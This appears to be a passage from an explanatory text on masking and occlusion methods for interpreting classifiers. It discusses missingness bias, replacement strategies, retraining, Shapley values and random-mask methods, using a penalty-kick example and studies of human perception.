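The hip study varied both the visible region and the stopping point, which showed how the usefulness of the hips as a cue changed over the run-up. At 160 milliseconds before contact, recreational goalkeepers who saw only the hips predicted left or right no better than chance, while skilled goalkeepers were already above chance.

A finer design hides one part during only one short interval. For example, the engineer could hide the kicking leg only in the last 80 milliseconds. If accuracy fell to 66% again, the classifier would appear to need the leg mainly at the end. If accuracy hardly changed, the leg might matter earlier, or the classifier might predict the leg's final position from the preceding frames. With six body parts and ten intervals, there are 60 masks, or 30,000 runs over 500 clips.

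*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) applies this design to models that detect depression from the brain's electrical activity. It hides 50 consecutive readings from one electrode at a time and moves the window 25 readings per step, so consecutive windows overlap by half. The researchers chose that length because a longer window could blur the location of a cue, while a shorter one might remove too little of a pattern spread over time. They then ranked the electrodes by the average size of the effects over time, ignoring whether each effect was positive or negative. This summary is simple, but it discards the timing and mixes evidence for the answer with evidence against it.

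### The smallest crop that people can recognise

Another kind of keep-only experiment shrinks the visible area until recognition fails. *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare people with the video model Side4Video. Its dataset, Epic-ReduAct, starts from 36 short first-person clips filmed in kitchens. The researchers cropped each clip towards each of its four corners and asked people online what action they saw. If at least half of the viewers recognised a crop, the researchers cropped it again, up to seven times in all. A recognised crop counted as minimal if fewer than half of the viewers recognised each of the four smaller crops made from it. In total, 4,360 people took part.

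On average, people's accuracy fell by 37 points from a minimal crop to the smaller crops inside it, while the model's confidence in the correct verb rose by almost 4 points. In the results for each verb, the model's confidence fell for 11 of the 14 verbs, with the largest drop, 19 points, for "turn on". The largest rise was 2.3 points. These changes can't average to a rise of almost 4 points, so the two results must come from different sets of crops. In both, the model's confidence changed much less than people's accuracy.

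The researchers also cut each minimal crop into five blocks of time and shuffled them, which disrupts the order of events but keeps every frame. People's accuracy fell by 25 points on average, and the model's confidence again rose by about 4. For washing, cutting and peeling, where the movements repeat, the model became more confident in 60% of the shuffled clips, compared with 26% for actions such as opening and pouring.

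The researchers conclude that people depend on a few critical details while the model degrades gradually, but the way they chose the crops guarantees part of this result. By definition, at least half of viewers recognise a minimal crop and fewer than half recognise the smaller ones, so people's accuracy has to fall at that step. A fall from 51% to 49% would meet this definition, and the actual fall of 37 points is much larger. The definition also places every comparison at the point where people start to fail, and the model may start to fail at a different point.

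In a 2016 study by Ullman and colleagues, recognition at the human boundary fell by 0.71 for people and only 0.14 for machines. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) repeated the search on the same photographs, but used a neural network's own confidence to decide which crops to keep. At the network's boundary, its confidence fell by 0.99. The network was designed to work with small image regions, so the choice of crops doesn't fully explain the change from 0.14 to 0.99. But the result disproves the idea that machines in general lose recognition gradually.

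Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, searched photographs for places where shifting a crop by one pixel, or shrinking it by two, changed whether a network's answer was correct. They then tested people on these crops. Across 40 pairs of crops, the networks' confidence differed by an average of 56 points and people's accuracy by 14.5. In these experiments, the drop was larger for whichever group, people or networks, had its failures used to choose the crops. The effect of such small changes is also a good reason to test several neighbouring crops before drawing a conclusion from one.

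Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues did not repeat their search using the model's failures, so the gradual decline may apply only to crops chosen by people. They also measured people by the share who answered correctly and the model by its confidence, and these two measures need not change at the same rate. The model's confidence was often already too low to fall much further. In their example of the verb "put", it was about 0.15 or less for 41% of the minimal crops.

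There is better evidence that people and the model use different cues. When cropping a clip further made people fail, the crop had removed an average of 24 percentage points of the handled object's visible area. For the model, the loss was about 14 points whether its answer became wrong or stayed right, so losing sight of the object explained little of its failures. In one clip of someone putting something down, the model answered "close" after a crop that kept most of the hand and object but removed 96% of the surrounding objects. It still answered "put" after another crop that kept 79% of the surrounding objects but only 3% of the handled object and 0.6% of the hand.

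## Choosing what to put in place of the removed information

When the engineer hides the kicking leg, she still has to give the penalty classifier a value for every pixel where the leg was, because most models accept only complete inputs. Whatever she puts there is called the replacement. If she makes the pixels black, the classifier processes them as it does the rest of the image, and black also occurs in boots, hair and shadows. The change in its prediction therefore combines the effect of losing the leg with the effect of the black patch itself, which is called missingness bias. The size of that bias depends on the replacement.

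### How far a mask can distort a prediction

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured this effect on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They divided each photograph into 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels, removed increasing numbers of squares, and compared two networks of similar size, ResNet-50 and ViT-S. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture and needs an unbroken grid of pixels, so they blacked out the removed squares. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which turns each square into a token that also records the square's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so they dropped the tokens for the removed squares.

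When half of the squares were blacked out at random, ResNet-50's answers were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the picture was removed, its new answers were already mostly unrelated to the photograph. The transformer's answers stayed spread across the classes, and when they changed, the new answer was usually related to the old one. For example, it called a partly removed flatworm a sea slug, while ResNet-50 called it a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were missing. ResNet-50's answers also changed quickly when the least relevant squares were removed first, so lost content can't be the main cause of the changes.

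This comparison changes both the network and the way of removing squares, so Jain and colleagues also tested the transformer with blacked-out squares. The transformer still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, and dropping the tokens instead reduced the bias further.

Black squares can still cause serious errors in transformers. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labelled "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the model's label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

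They measure the bias by comparing how often the model gives each answer with and without random masks:

bias = D(answer frequencies with masks ‖ answer frequencies without masks)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the resampling experiments above. Suppose the penalty classifier answers "left" for 250 of the 500 clips, but for 350 when black squares cover random parts of them. The bias is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.08. The masks have to fall at random, because a mask that always hides the same cue could shift the balance of answers by removing real evidence. A score of zero means the overall balance didn't shift, but individual answers may still have changed, since changes in opposite directions can cancel out, as they can in accuracy.

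### What each replacement keeps and destroys

| Replacement | What it keeps | What it destroys or adds | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour or token | The place and outline of the hidden part | Destroys the content, adds a patch or symbol that may be unfamiliar | What happens when this particular patch covers the part? |
| Blur | Rough shapes, colours and movement | Destroys fine detail | Does the model need the detail? |
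| Dataset average | The typical value | Destroys what is special about this example, may add values that never occur together | What happens when this part becomes average? |
| Values from other examples | Realistic content for the part itself | Destroys its match with the rest | Does the prediction follow this part when the rest stays the same? |
| Generated content | A realistic whole, including what the rest implies about the part | Destroys only what the rest doesn't imply | What does the part add to the rest? |
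| Dropped token | The other tokens | Destroys the content and, in text, often the grammar and word positions | What does the model predict from the remaining tokens? |
| Blocked attention | Every word in its place | Destroys the model's access to the hidden word | Does the model need to read this word? |
| Masking inside the network | The visible region | Destroys the hidden content at every layer | What does the model predict from the visible region? |

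Changing the fill colour doesn't remove the problem. Jain and colleagues also tried the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each picture and a random colour for each pixel, and ResNet-50 behaved much as it did with black. For photographs, the dataset average is close to a constant colour, because averaging thousands of unrelated pictures gives a flat grey. In a table of patient data, the average can be a value that no patient has. If "pregnant" is coded as 0 or 1, for example, its average might be 0.03.

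In text, the usual constant is a mask token, a symbol that stands for a missing word. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates a problem with this choice, using a model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To measure how much the word "awful" matters, an experimenter replaces it with the mask token and compares the two outputs. But if the mask token never appeared in training, the training data did not determine the model's output for it. That output depends largely on the random numbers from which training started, so the measured importance of "awful" partly depends on them too. One check is to train several copies of the model from different random starts. If the effect of a mask varies much more across the copies than their ordinary predictions do, the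 replacement is probably the cause.

Blur leaves the input closer to a normal picture. Jain and colleagues found that it reduced ResNet-50's bias without eliminating it. But they could still roughly make out the contents of completely blurred photographs, so a model may be able to as well. Blurring the kicking leg would leave most of its swing visible, so the classifier may still depend heavily on the leg even if accuracy doesn't drop.

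Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from text. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured the accuracy of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two classification tasks. Accuracy was highest when they used the mask token or blocked attention to the removed words. For BERT on film reviews, replacing words with a vector of zeros scored up to 10.5 points lower than using the mask token. For RoBERTa on the same reviews, deleting the words scored up to 4.7 points lower than blocking attention. The most natural-looking method had another language model suggest words for the gaps and combined the predictions over those suggestions. Surprisingly, it was often more than 10 points behind the best method.

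Higher accuracy has been taken as a sign that the altered text is more familiar to the model. This is reasonable for constants, which contain no evidence of their own, but less so for generated words. If a generator replaces "a dull film" with "a lovely film" in a review, the new sentence is ordinary English and the model should change its answer.

Recent studies of language models often avoid deleting words. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, a 2025 paper, blocks attention to a word instead, because deleting it would shift the later words and require tokenizing the text again. The block should be in place while the model processes the prompt. Otherwise, the representations of later words may already contain information from the hidden word when the answer begins.

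For models that take both pictures and text, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) alters the picture's pixels and re-encodes the whole picture at each step. Re-encoding is sensible because the tokens for neighbouring regions may otherwise still contain information about the removed region. The paper replaces words in the question with a padding token, a filler normally used to make inputs equally long. Because the picture and the question get different replacements, a bigger drop for one of them doesn't by itself show that the model relies on it more.

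### Filling from the whole dataset or from what remains

Values taken from other examples and generated content both look realistic, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same cue. Marginal filling draws the missing value from its overall distribution, ignoring the rest of the input, while conditional filling draws it from its distribution given the rest of the input.

Suppose the penalty clips have only two cues, the hips and the standing foot, and each points left or right. Each direction is equally common, and the two cues agree in 90% of clips. Suppose the classifier uses only the hips. It gives "right" a confidence of 0.9 when the hips point right and 0.1 when they point left. In one clip both cues point right, so the confidence is 0.9. The engineer hides the hips and averages the confidence over many replacements.

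| How she fills in the hips | Hips pointing right | Average confidence in "right" | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal: from any clip | 50% | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Conditional: from clips where the foot points right | 90% | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 | 0.08 |

The classifier uses only the hips, but conditional filling makes them seem to matter very little. It also makes the foot look nearly sufficient by itself. Showing only the foot keeps the confidence at 0.82 because the filling method uses the foot's direction to fill in hips that usually point the same way.

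Marginal filling gives the right answer about this classifier, but half of its replacements combine a right-pointing foot with left-pointing hips, which happens in only 10% of real clips with a right-pointing foot. A classifier that used both cues might respond erratically to such a rare combination. So marginal filling is better for testing whether the model's output depends on a cue, as long as the mismatched inputs aren't too odd, while conditional filling is better for measuring how much the cue adds once the rest of the input is known.

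Image generators usually fill a gap conditionally, based on the rest of the image. Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021) warn in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* that this can hide cues the model uses. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) give an example in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*. If an experimenter removes a dog's snout and asks a generator to fill the gap, it may well draw another snout. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) also point out in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* that generated content may look convincing to people and still differ from the model's training data.

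Popescu and colleagues propose knockoffs, which are artificial values designed to fit the original distribution while resembling the original input as little as possible. In their tests on handwritten digits, many knockoffs looked like a typical example of the same digit, so they still revealed the answer. The formal guarantee is only that a knockoff adds no information about the answer for someone who already has the original, so it can still contain such information once the original is removed.

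Even marginal filling can leave some evidence in place. In the example above, half of the replacement hips point the same way as the original. *ICE* (2026), which tests explanations of language models, similarly warns that replacement words taken from similar text may preserve some of the signal, making the original words look less important than they are. Averaging over many replacements makes the estimate steadier but doesn't remove this underestimate. It helps to report results separately for replacement hips that point the other way.

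### Masking inside the network

Balasubramanian and Feizi developed layer masking to let a convolutional network process only the visible part of a picture, much as a transformer can after tokens are dropped. It keeps the network's weights and changes how each layer handles the mask:

1. Before a layer runs, fill a narrow band inside the hidden region with averages of the neighbouring visible values. Without this band, the network would detect an artificial edge at the border of the mask.
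2. Run the layer, and keep every output that depends on at least one visible value.
3. Set the other outputs to zero, and pass the updated mask to the next layer.
4. When the network finally averages over the whole picture, correct for the missing area.

ResNet-50 still classified more than 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly with half of the 16 × 16 squares removed at random. The following figures are its average accuracy as the removed share rises from 0% to 100% of the picture.

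| Replacement | Random squares first | Most relevant squares first | Least relevant squares first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 18% | 34% | 58% |
| Grey | 24% | 37% | 62% |
| Layer masking | 58% | 48% | 70% |

When the removed parts of a picture were replaced with black squares, removing random parts did more damage than removing the most relevant parts first. This should not happen if the score measures lost content. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered black squares look like a maze or a crossword, while the most relevant squares tend to lie together. With layer masking, removing the most relevant squares first does the most damage, as expected.

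### When the mask's outline gives the answer away

A mask can also make a prediction better than it should be. Balasubramanian and Feizi took photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly and covered the main object with a mask that matched its exact outline. All the masks hid the same pixels, but the network was right more often with black or grey than with layer masking. A black patch shaped like sunglasses, for example, still looks a lot like sunglasses. The mask's colour can also mislead the network, which often took a prairie grouse for a black grouse when the mask was black.

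To separate the effect of the outline from that of the colour, each mask was cut into quarters and each quarter was moved to the opposite corner. The masked area stayed the same size but no longer resembled the object. This usually exposes part of the object, so accuracy should rise. But for some classes, such as T-shirts, accuracy with a constant colour was higher with the original mask, which hid the whole object. The test doesn't isolate the outline perfectly, because scattered pieces of black or grey can also confuse the network more than layer masking does. Still, the T-shirt result is hard to explain unless the network was using the shape of the mask.

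The penalty classifier could likewise use the shape of a mask over the kicking leg. Suppose the engineer got her earlier score of 66% by covering the leg with a loose grey oval that moved with it. She now greys out only the area inside the leg's outline, and the score is 76%. Both masks hide every pixel of the leg, but the second still shows its swing. With that mask alone, she would have estimated the leg's effect at 4 points, compared with 14 using the oval.

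The oval also covers more grass, which might account for some of the difference. To check, she can cover the exact outline of the leg together with the outline of a leg from a kick to the other side. The combined shape no longer indicates left or right, and it covers only a little more of the picture. If accuracy falls back to about 66%, the outline was revealing the direction.

### Retraining on masked inputs

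Another way to deal with unfamiliar masks is to train the network on masked pictures. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) did this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* to test methods that rank pixels by importance. Their procedure, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), replaces the top-ranked pixels in both the training and the test pictures with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch and measures how far accuracy falls. They trained five networks for each condition because training varies from run to run.

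Their control experiment replaced a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels in each picture. A ResNet-50 trained on unaltered ImageNet pictures scored 76.7% on unaltered pictures and 0.5% on the altered ones. Networks retrained on the altered pictures scored 63.5%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore contained enough information for fairly accurate predictions, and most of the original network's drop in accuracy occurred because the altered pictures were unlike those it was trained on.

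But the 63.5% comes from new networks, which may use different cues, so it measures the availability of cues, not the original network's reliance on them. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model, but argue that if accuracy drops even after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. That is often a fair guess, but the original model may not have used an informative cue, just as the penalty classifier seemed not to use the hips.

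Retraining doesn't eliminate the influence of the mask's shape either. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed 90% of the area of bird photographs without using any information about the model. After retraining, accuracy was 62% when they removed scattered pixels and 5% when they removed a single rectangle. Neighbouring pixels can make up for scattered missing pixels but not for a large missing block. For the same reason, blurring an importance map improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring can't add information about the model. A map may therefore get a good ROAR score partly because it removes large patches.

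A stronger reply to the different-model objection is to train the model on masked inputs from the start, then use and test that same model. Hase and colleagues added a masked copy of every example to the training data of their text classifiers. Accuracy on normal text fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. Accuracy on masked text rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacements almost disappeared.

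Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, did something similar with RoBERTa on 16 datasets. In each training batch, they left half of the examples whole and masked a random share of the words, from 0% to 100%, in each of the others. This didn't hurt performance on normal text. When they masked every word, leaving only the length of the text, models with ordinary training did worse than always choosing the most common answer, but models trained with masks did not. They also compared the networks' internal activations on masked test examples with those on validation data, and found that the two were consistently similar only in the models trained with masks.

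This answers the objection only if the experimenter can still choose how to train the model. Training with masks may also teach a model to use backup cues, so its results may not apply to an otherwise identical model trained without them. And a mask's outline can still reveal the shape of what it covers. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 whose training had included grey patches. It was much more robust to grey masks, but it still seemed to use the masks' shape to recognise classes such as sunglasses.

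For a finished model, Sridhar and colleagues offer a correction called MCal, which takes less computation than retraining. It leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only the raw scores it produces for masked inputs. MCal fits a linear formula to turn those scores back into the answers the model gave before masking. With two possible answers, the formula has only six adjustable numbers. MCal reduced the bias in models for images, text and tables, and often did better than retraining. XGBoost, a popular model for tabular data, has a built-in way of handling missing data, but using it made the bias worse on two medical tables.

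MCal can correct a general drift towards "healthy", but its formula uses only the scores, so it can't show whether a particular scan scored low because of the black squares themselves or because they covered the tumour. It also needs the model's raw scores, which companies that sell access to language models don't always provide.

### Testing with two unlike replacements

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that deletion results depend on how the experimenter deletes, and advises comparing methods under identical changes to the input. This makes the comparison fair, but it may distort every method's results in the same way. *ICE* recommends using at least two kinds of replacement, with random removals for comparison. When results differ between replacements, it treats the difference as real uncertainty about the explanation.

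The replacements should have different weaknesses. Black and grey are too alike, since both leave a flat patch with the same outline. A loose grey oval and the same body part from another clip are a better pair. The oval looks unnatural but contains no evidence about direction, while the body part looks natural but may contain some. For a language model, the engineer could block attention to a phrase in one test and replace it with a phrase from another text in the next.

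She repeats the masking experiment on the 500 penalty clips with both replacements.

| Part hidden | Fall with a grey oval | Fall with the part from another clip |
|---|---|---|
| Kicking leg | 14 points | 19 points |
| Standing foot | 3 points | 4 points |
| Hips | 1 point | 7 points |

The kicking leg ranks first with both replacements, so she can report that with some confidence. The hips rank last when replaced with grey but second when replaced with hips from other clips. Perhaps the classifier does well without the hips but makes mistakes when they point the other way, as they do in about half of the substitutions. The editing may also have left a visible seam around the hips. She should report both columns and say that the order of the hips and the standing foot depends on the replacement.

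## Handling cues that duplicate or depend on one another

Hiding the standing foot with a grey oval lowered the penalty classifier's score by 3 points, and hiding the hips the same way lowered it by 1. If the two cues had separate effects, hiding both should lower the score by about 4. The engineer tests this by hiding both in the same 500 clips.

| Part hidden | Correct out of 500 | Accuracy | Fall |
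|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 80% | – |
| Standing foot | 385 | 77% | 3 points |
| Hips | 395 | 79% | 1 point |
| Both | 310 | 62% | 18 points |

Either cue can probably substitute for the other. This would explain why both looked unimportant when masked separately, although together they account for more than half of the classifier's 30-point advantage over chance. The classifier scored just 52% when it saw only the hips, so the hips probably help it only in combination with something else, such as the kicking leg.

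Two ovals also cover more of the picture than one, so the engineer should check that hiding the hips and an equal area of grass doesn't reduce the model's performance nearly as much as hiding both cues.

### Interactions and Shapley values

The interaction between two cues is the fall when both are hidden minus the two separate falls:

interaction = 18 − 3 − 1 = 14 points

An interaction of zero means that the effects add up. A positive interaction means that each cue makes up for the loss of the other, and a negative one means that the cues depend on each other. Suppose a classifier can use the kicking foot and the hips only in combination, so that hiding either or both lowers its score by 12 points. The interaction is the fall from hiding both minus the two single falls, or 12 − 12 − 12 = −12. Adding up the single falls would count the same 12 points twice.

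Many papers measure what a cue adds when it is shown, which reverses the sign. In those papers, duplicate cues have a negative interaction.

The engineer may also want to divide the 18-point drop between the foot and the hips. Shapley values, which come from a 1950s method for sharing a team's winnings among its members, do this by averaging each part's effect over the orders in which she could hide the parts. Hiding the foot first lowers the score by 3 points. Hiding it after the hips lowers the score by 17, because the total drop goes from 1 to 18, so the foot's average is 10. The hips account for 1 point if hidden first and 15 if hidden second, so their average is 8, and the two averages add up to 18.

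With *n* parts, the Shapley value of part *i* is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where *S* runs over every set of parts that leaves out *i*, |S| is the number of parts in the set, and *v* is the accuracy, or another output, when only those parts are visible. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in *S* come before *i*.

Shapley values don't show how much of a cue's score comes from its interaction with other cues. Two cues with separate effects of 10 and 8 points and no interaction would get the same values as the foot and the hips. Removing only the hips causes a 1-point fall, although their Shapley value is 8 points. It is best to publish the fall for each cue removed alone, and the interaction, alongside the Shapley values.

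Exact Shapley values require testing every combination of visible and hidden parts. Six body parts have 64 combinations, which is manageable, but twenty have more than a million.

### Random windows

An experimenter can also hide parts at random many times, instead of choosing combinations, and see which parts tended to be visible when the prediction was right. Vision scientists used this method on people before anyone used it on neural networks. In 2001, Gosselin and Schyns introduced a version called "bubbles", which covers the whole picture and reveals parts of it through soft-edged windows at random places. Researchers have used it to find which regions of a face people rely on to judge its gender.

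Jalali and colleagues tested whether the bubbles method would work on sports film. Ordinary spatial occlusion depends on the experimenter's guesses about what to hide, and editing body parts out of film is slow. They recruited 15 novices and 15 club-level tennis players to predict the direction of serves and forehand ground strokes. Each clip ran from 800 milliseconds before the racquet met the ball to 200 milliseconds after. Participants answered by stepping left or right before a deadline set from their own practice trials.

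There were three versions. Temporal bubbles showed the whole picture at random moments, spatial bubbles showed random places throughout the clip, and spatiotemporal bubbles showed random places for a short time each. Every bubble was brightest at its centre and faded towards its edges. Where bubbles overlapped, the visibility of a point was

visibility = 1 − (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)(1 − b₃)…

where each *b* is the strength of one bubble at that point, from 0 to 1. The computer added bubbles when a participant was doing badly and removed them when the task got too easy, aiming for 75% correct. Limits on the number of bubbles kept the averages lower, at 59% to 71%.

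For each participant, the researchers then calculated

map = (sum of the visibility patterns on correct trials) − (sum on incorrect trials)

A positive value on this map doesn't necessarily mean that a frame was useful. Suppose someone gets 270 of 384 trials right, and one frame is visible in 192 of them. If the frame is useless, about 135 of those 192 trials will be correct and 57 incorrect, a difference of +78. So the researchers shuffled the labels "correct" and "incorrect" among the trials 2,000 times and recalculated the map each time. If the real count for this frame is 150 correct and 42 incorrect, its value is +108. Shuffling would give an average of 78 with a standard deviation of about 9, so the frame's value is more than three standard deviations above the average expected by chance.

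A second randomization test combined the participants' maps. At a useless frame, a participant's score is as likely to fall below zero as above it, so reversing the sign of some participants' maps should make no difference. The researchers reversed signs at random 1,999 times and recorded the largest value in the combined map each time. A frame counted as significant only if its value exceeded 95% of these maximums, which guards against a frame in a long clip appearing useful by chance. They ran a similar test on clusters of neighbouring frames. A significant cluster contains useful information, but not necessarily in every frame.

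With temporal bubbles, the informative period for ground strokes ran from about 50 milliseconds before contact to 100 milliseconds after it, and the result for serves was similar. Novices and players did not differ significantly. Jalali and colleagues point out that their players were not elite. The clips also showed the start of the ball's flight, so participants had less need to read the opponent's body.

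Spatial bubbles picked out an area covering the racquet, arm and head. The researchers think this mostly reflects the ball leaving the racquet, and that the filmed players may have turned their heads to follow it. They warn that people who can use the head as a cue may do so only because the bubbles often hide the ball, much as fencers look elsewhere when an occluding mask hides the opponent's trunk.

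### Smearing and a false early signal

Bubbles blur the result because a bubble that reveals one frame partly reveals the frames around it. In simulations where a single frame contained all the useful information, the map also showed high values for neighbouring frames, and wider bubbles spread the peak further. But when the simulated viewer had to see two moments 200 milliseconds apart to do well, very narrow bubbles seldom revealed both, and the peaks shrank.

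The temporal bubbles had a standard deviation of 25 milliseconds, so a bubble centred on the moment of contact still had about 14% of its peak strength 50 milliseconds earlier. The 50 milliseconds before contact could therefore seem informative only because the bubbles that revealed them also revealed the ball's flight.

The spatiotemporal version marked a region as informative from about 600 to 100 milliseconds before contact, at the place on the screen where the racquet would later meet the ball, even though in the ground-stroke clips the player hadn't arrived there yet and the region showed mostly plain blue backdrop. A similar region appeared for serves, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Jalali and colleagues suspect that an early bubble drew the participant's attention to that place, which made a later bubble there more useful. They couldn't rule out that participants had learned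 subtle differences between the clips. They tentatively advise using only temporal or only spatial bubbles.

A frozen model's maps can contain the same kind of error, even though the model has no gaze to attract. Averaging over random masks raises the score of any part that makes another visible part more useful, even if the first part contains no information about the answer.

### What the follow-up found about expertise

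*Information Accrual From the Period Preceding Racket-Ball Contact for Tennis Ground Strokes* removed the ball's flight by ending every clip at contact. All 43 participants were tennis players, and 34 took part in each of the temporal and spatial experiments. Even without bubbles, they predicted only 63% of the shots correctly. The temporal map now showed an informative period beginning about 83 milliseconds before contact. Since no clip went past contact, this period cannot reflect information from the ball's flight blurred into earlier times, so players must have used the opponent's movement.

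The evidence about expertise is weaker. Participants who predicted better had stronger peaks in the same final 83 milliseconds. But the bubbles method produces mostly noise when someone is guessing, so this pattern would appear even if every successful player used the same cue. Years of experience and official playing standard did not predict accuracy. Matches played per year did, but only after the researchers excluded one person who claimed to play 150, and they call that result tentative. The study had no novice group.

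The spatial map was unconvincing because its largest region lay mostly away from where the opponent stood at contact, and a region over the torso was not significant in the analysis comparing better and worse performers.

The study also found no cues from earlier in the stroke, whereas Rowe and colleagues had found that experts performed above chance when the film stopped 120 milliseconds before contact. One possible reason is that the bubbles method needs many trials, especially when people are close to guessing. Another is that players need to see a longer stretch of movement, which random windows break up but a film that stops early leaves intact.

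### Random masks for models

A model can supply the thousands of trials that people can't. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, applied random masks to image classifiers. They define the importance of a pixel as

importance of pixel *i* = average confidence in the chosen answer over all masks that leave *i* visible

RISE makes each mask by switching each cell of a 7 × 7 grid on or off with equal probability, enlarging the grid to the size of the picture with soft edges, and shifting it by a random amount. The experiments used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. RISE differs from bubbles mainly in that it uses the model's confidence, while Jalali and colleagues had only right and wrong answers.

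Suppose the engineer working with the penalty clips hides the foot and the hips at random, each half of the time, and averages accuracy instead of confidence. When the foot is visible, accuracy is 80% with the hips visible and 79% with them hidden, for an average of 79.5%. When the hips are visible, accuracy is 80% with the foot visible and 77% with it hidden, for an average of 78.5%. For a useless part, the average would be the same as the overall average, 74.5%. Both cues stand out because each is sometimes visible while the other is hidden.

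The average when a part is visible minus the average when it is hidden is 10 points for the foot and 8 for the hips. With two parts, these differences are the Shapley values. With more parts, the differences and the Shapley values generally aren't equal, because Shapley values give equal total weight to every number of visible parts, while most random masks of this kind leave about half of the parts visible. The difference calculated with equal weight for every mask is called the Banzhaf value.

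Petsiuk and colleagues tested their RISE maps by deleting pixels in order of importance and averaging the model's confidence as the picture disappeared. A lower score is better, since removing what the model uses should lower its confidence quickly. On ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108, compared with 0.142 for a sliding square and 0.122 for LIME, another method based on random masks. But RISE had 8,000 runs to LIME's 1,000, and the sliding square was twice as wide as a RISE cell, so the scores don't isolate the benefit of random masks.

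Missingness bias is a bigger worry. RISE darkens about half of each picture, enough to badly distort ResNet-50's predictions in experiments by Jain and colleagues. The soft edges and larger cells probably help, but they may not solve the problem. RISE maps can also be noisy. The method is still in use. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) ran it with 4,000 masks per image as a comparison for methods that need access to the network's internals.

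### What each method fits to the masked trials

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies 26 explanation methods by how they remove information, which output they measure and how they summarise the effects. Ordinary occlusion, RISE, LIME and Shapley methods can use the same masks and output and differ only in how they summarise the effects.

LIME summarises the trials with a formula that adds up separate effects:

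output ≈ w₀ + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

Here *m* is 1 for a visible part and 0 for a hidden one, and the weights *w* are the scores. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) explain in *SPEX* that LIME gives more influence to masks that hide little and pushes small weights to zero. KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, fits the same kind of formula but gives most influence to masks that hide almost nothing or almost everything. Another way to estimate Shapley values is to remove the parts one at a time in random orders and average the change each part causes.

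| Method | What it calculates from the trials | Which masks count most |
|---|---|---|
| Single occlusion | The fall when one part disappears | Only masks that hide one part |
| Bubbles | Visibility on correct trials minus visibility on incorrect trials | All equally |
| RISE | Average output when the part is visible | All equally |
| LIME | Weights in a sum of separate effects | Those that hide little |
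| KernelSHAP | Weights in a sum, as estimates of Shapley values | Those that hide very little or nearly everything |

A sum of separate effects cannot describe duplicate cues exactly. If all four combinations count equally, the best such formula for the penalty classifier is 65.5 + 10 × foot + 8 × hips. It predicts 83.5% with both visible, where the true figure is 80%, and 65.5% with both hidden, where it is 62%. Researchers often measure the fit by R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the formula accounts for, which is 0.77 here. Adding an interaction makes the fit perfect:

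accuracy = 62 + 17 × foot + 15 × hips − 14 × foot × hips

The last number is the interaction from before, negative because this formula describes what the parts add when they are visible.

### Long texts

A text of 100 sentences has about 10³⁰ possible masks. Random masks are practical at that length only if most sentences don't matter. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, relied on this to find which sentences of a supplied text led a language model to a statement. Their procedure has four steps:

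1. Keep the model's original response.
2. Delete a random half or so of the sentences, many times, and record the probability that the model would still give that response.
3. Convert each probability to log-odds.
4. Fit a sum of separate effects, with a penalty (called LASSO) that sets most of the weights to zero.

ContextCite fit one context of 98 sentences accurately with 32 masked runs, about a third of the number needed to remove each sentence in turn. On three datasets and two small models, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat both that one-at-a-time method and scores based on attention and gradients. In another test, it ranked malicious instructions planted in the text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

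Random deletion also helps when a text states the same fact twice. Removing either sentence alone may change nothing, but in about half of the random runs the other copy is missing, and then the remaining one matters. ContextCite would therefore give both copies some credit, but like the formula for the foot and the hips, it would overestimate the loss from removing only one.

Kang and colleagues developed SPEX to find interactions between words in texts that can run to about 1,000 words or more. In one of their examples, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately gave "never" and "fails" positive scores, while SPEX identified the pair as a double negative.

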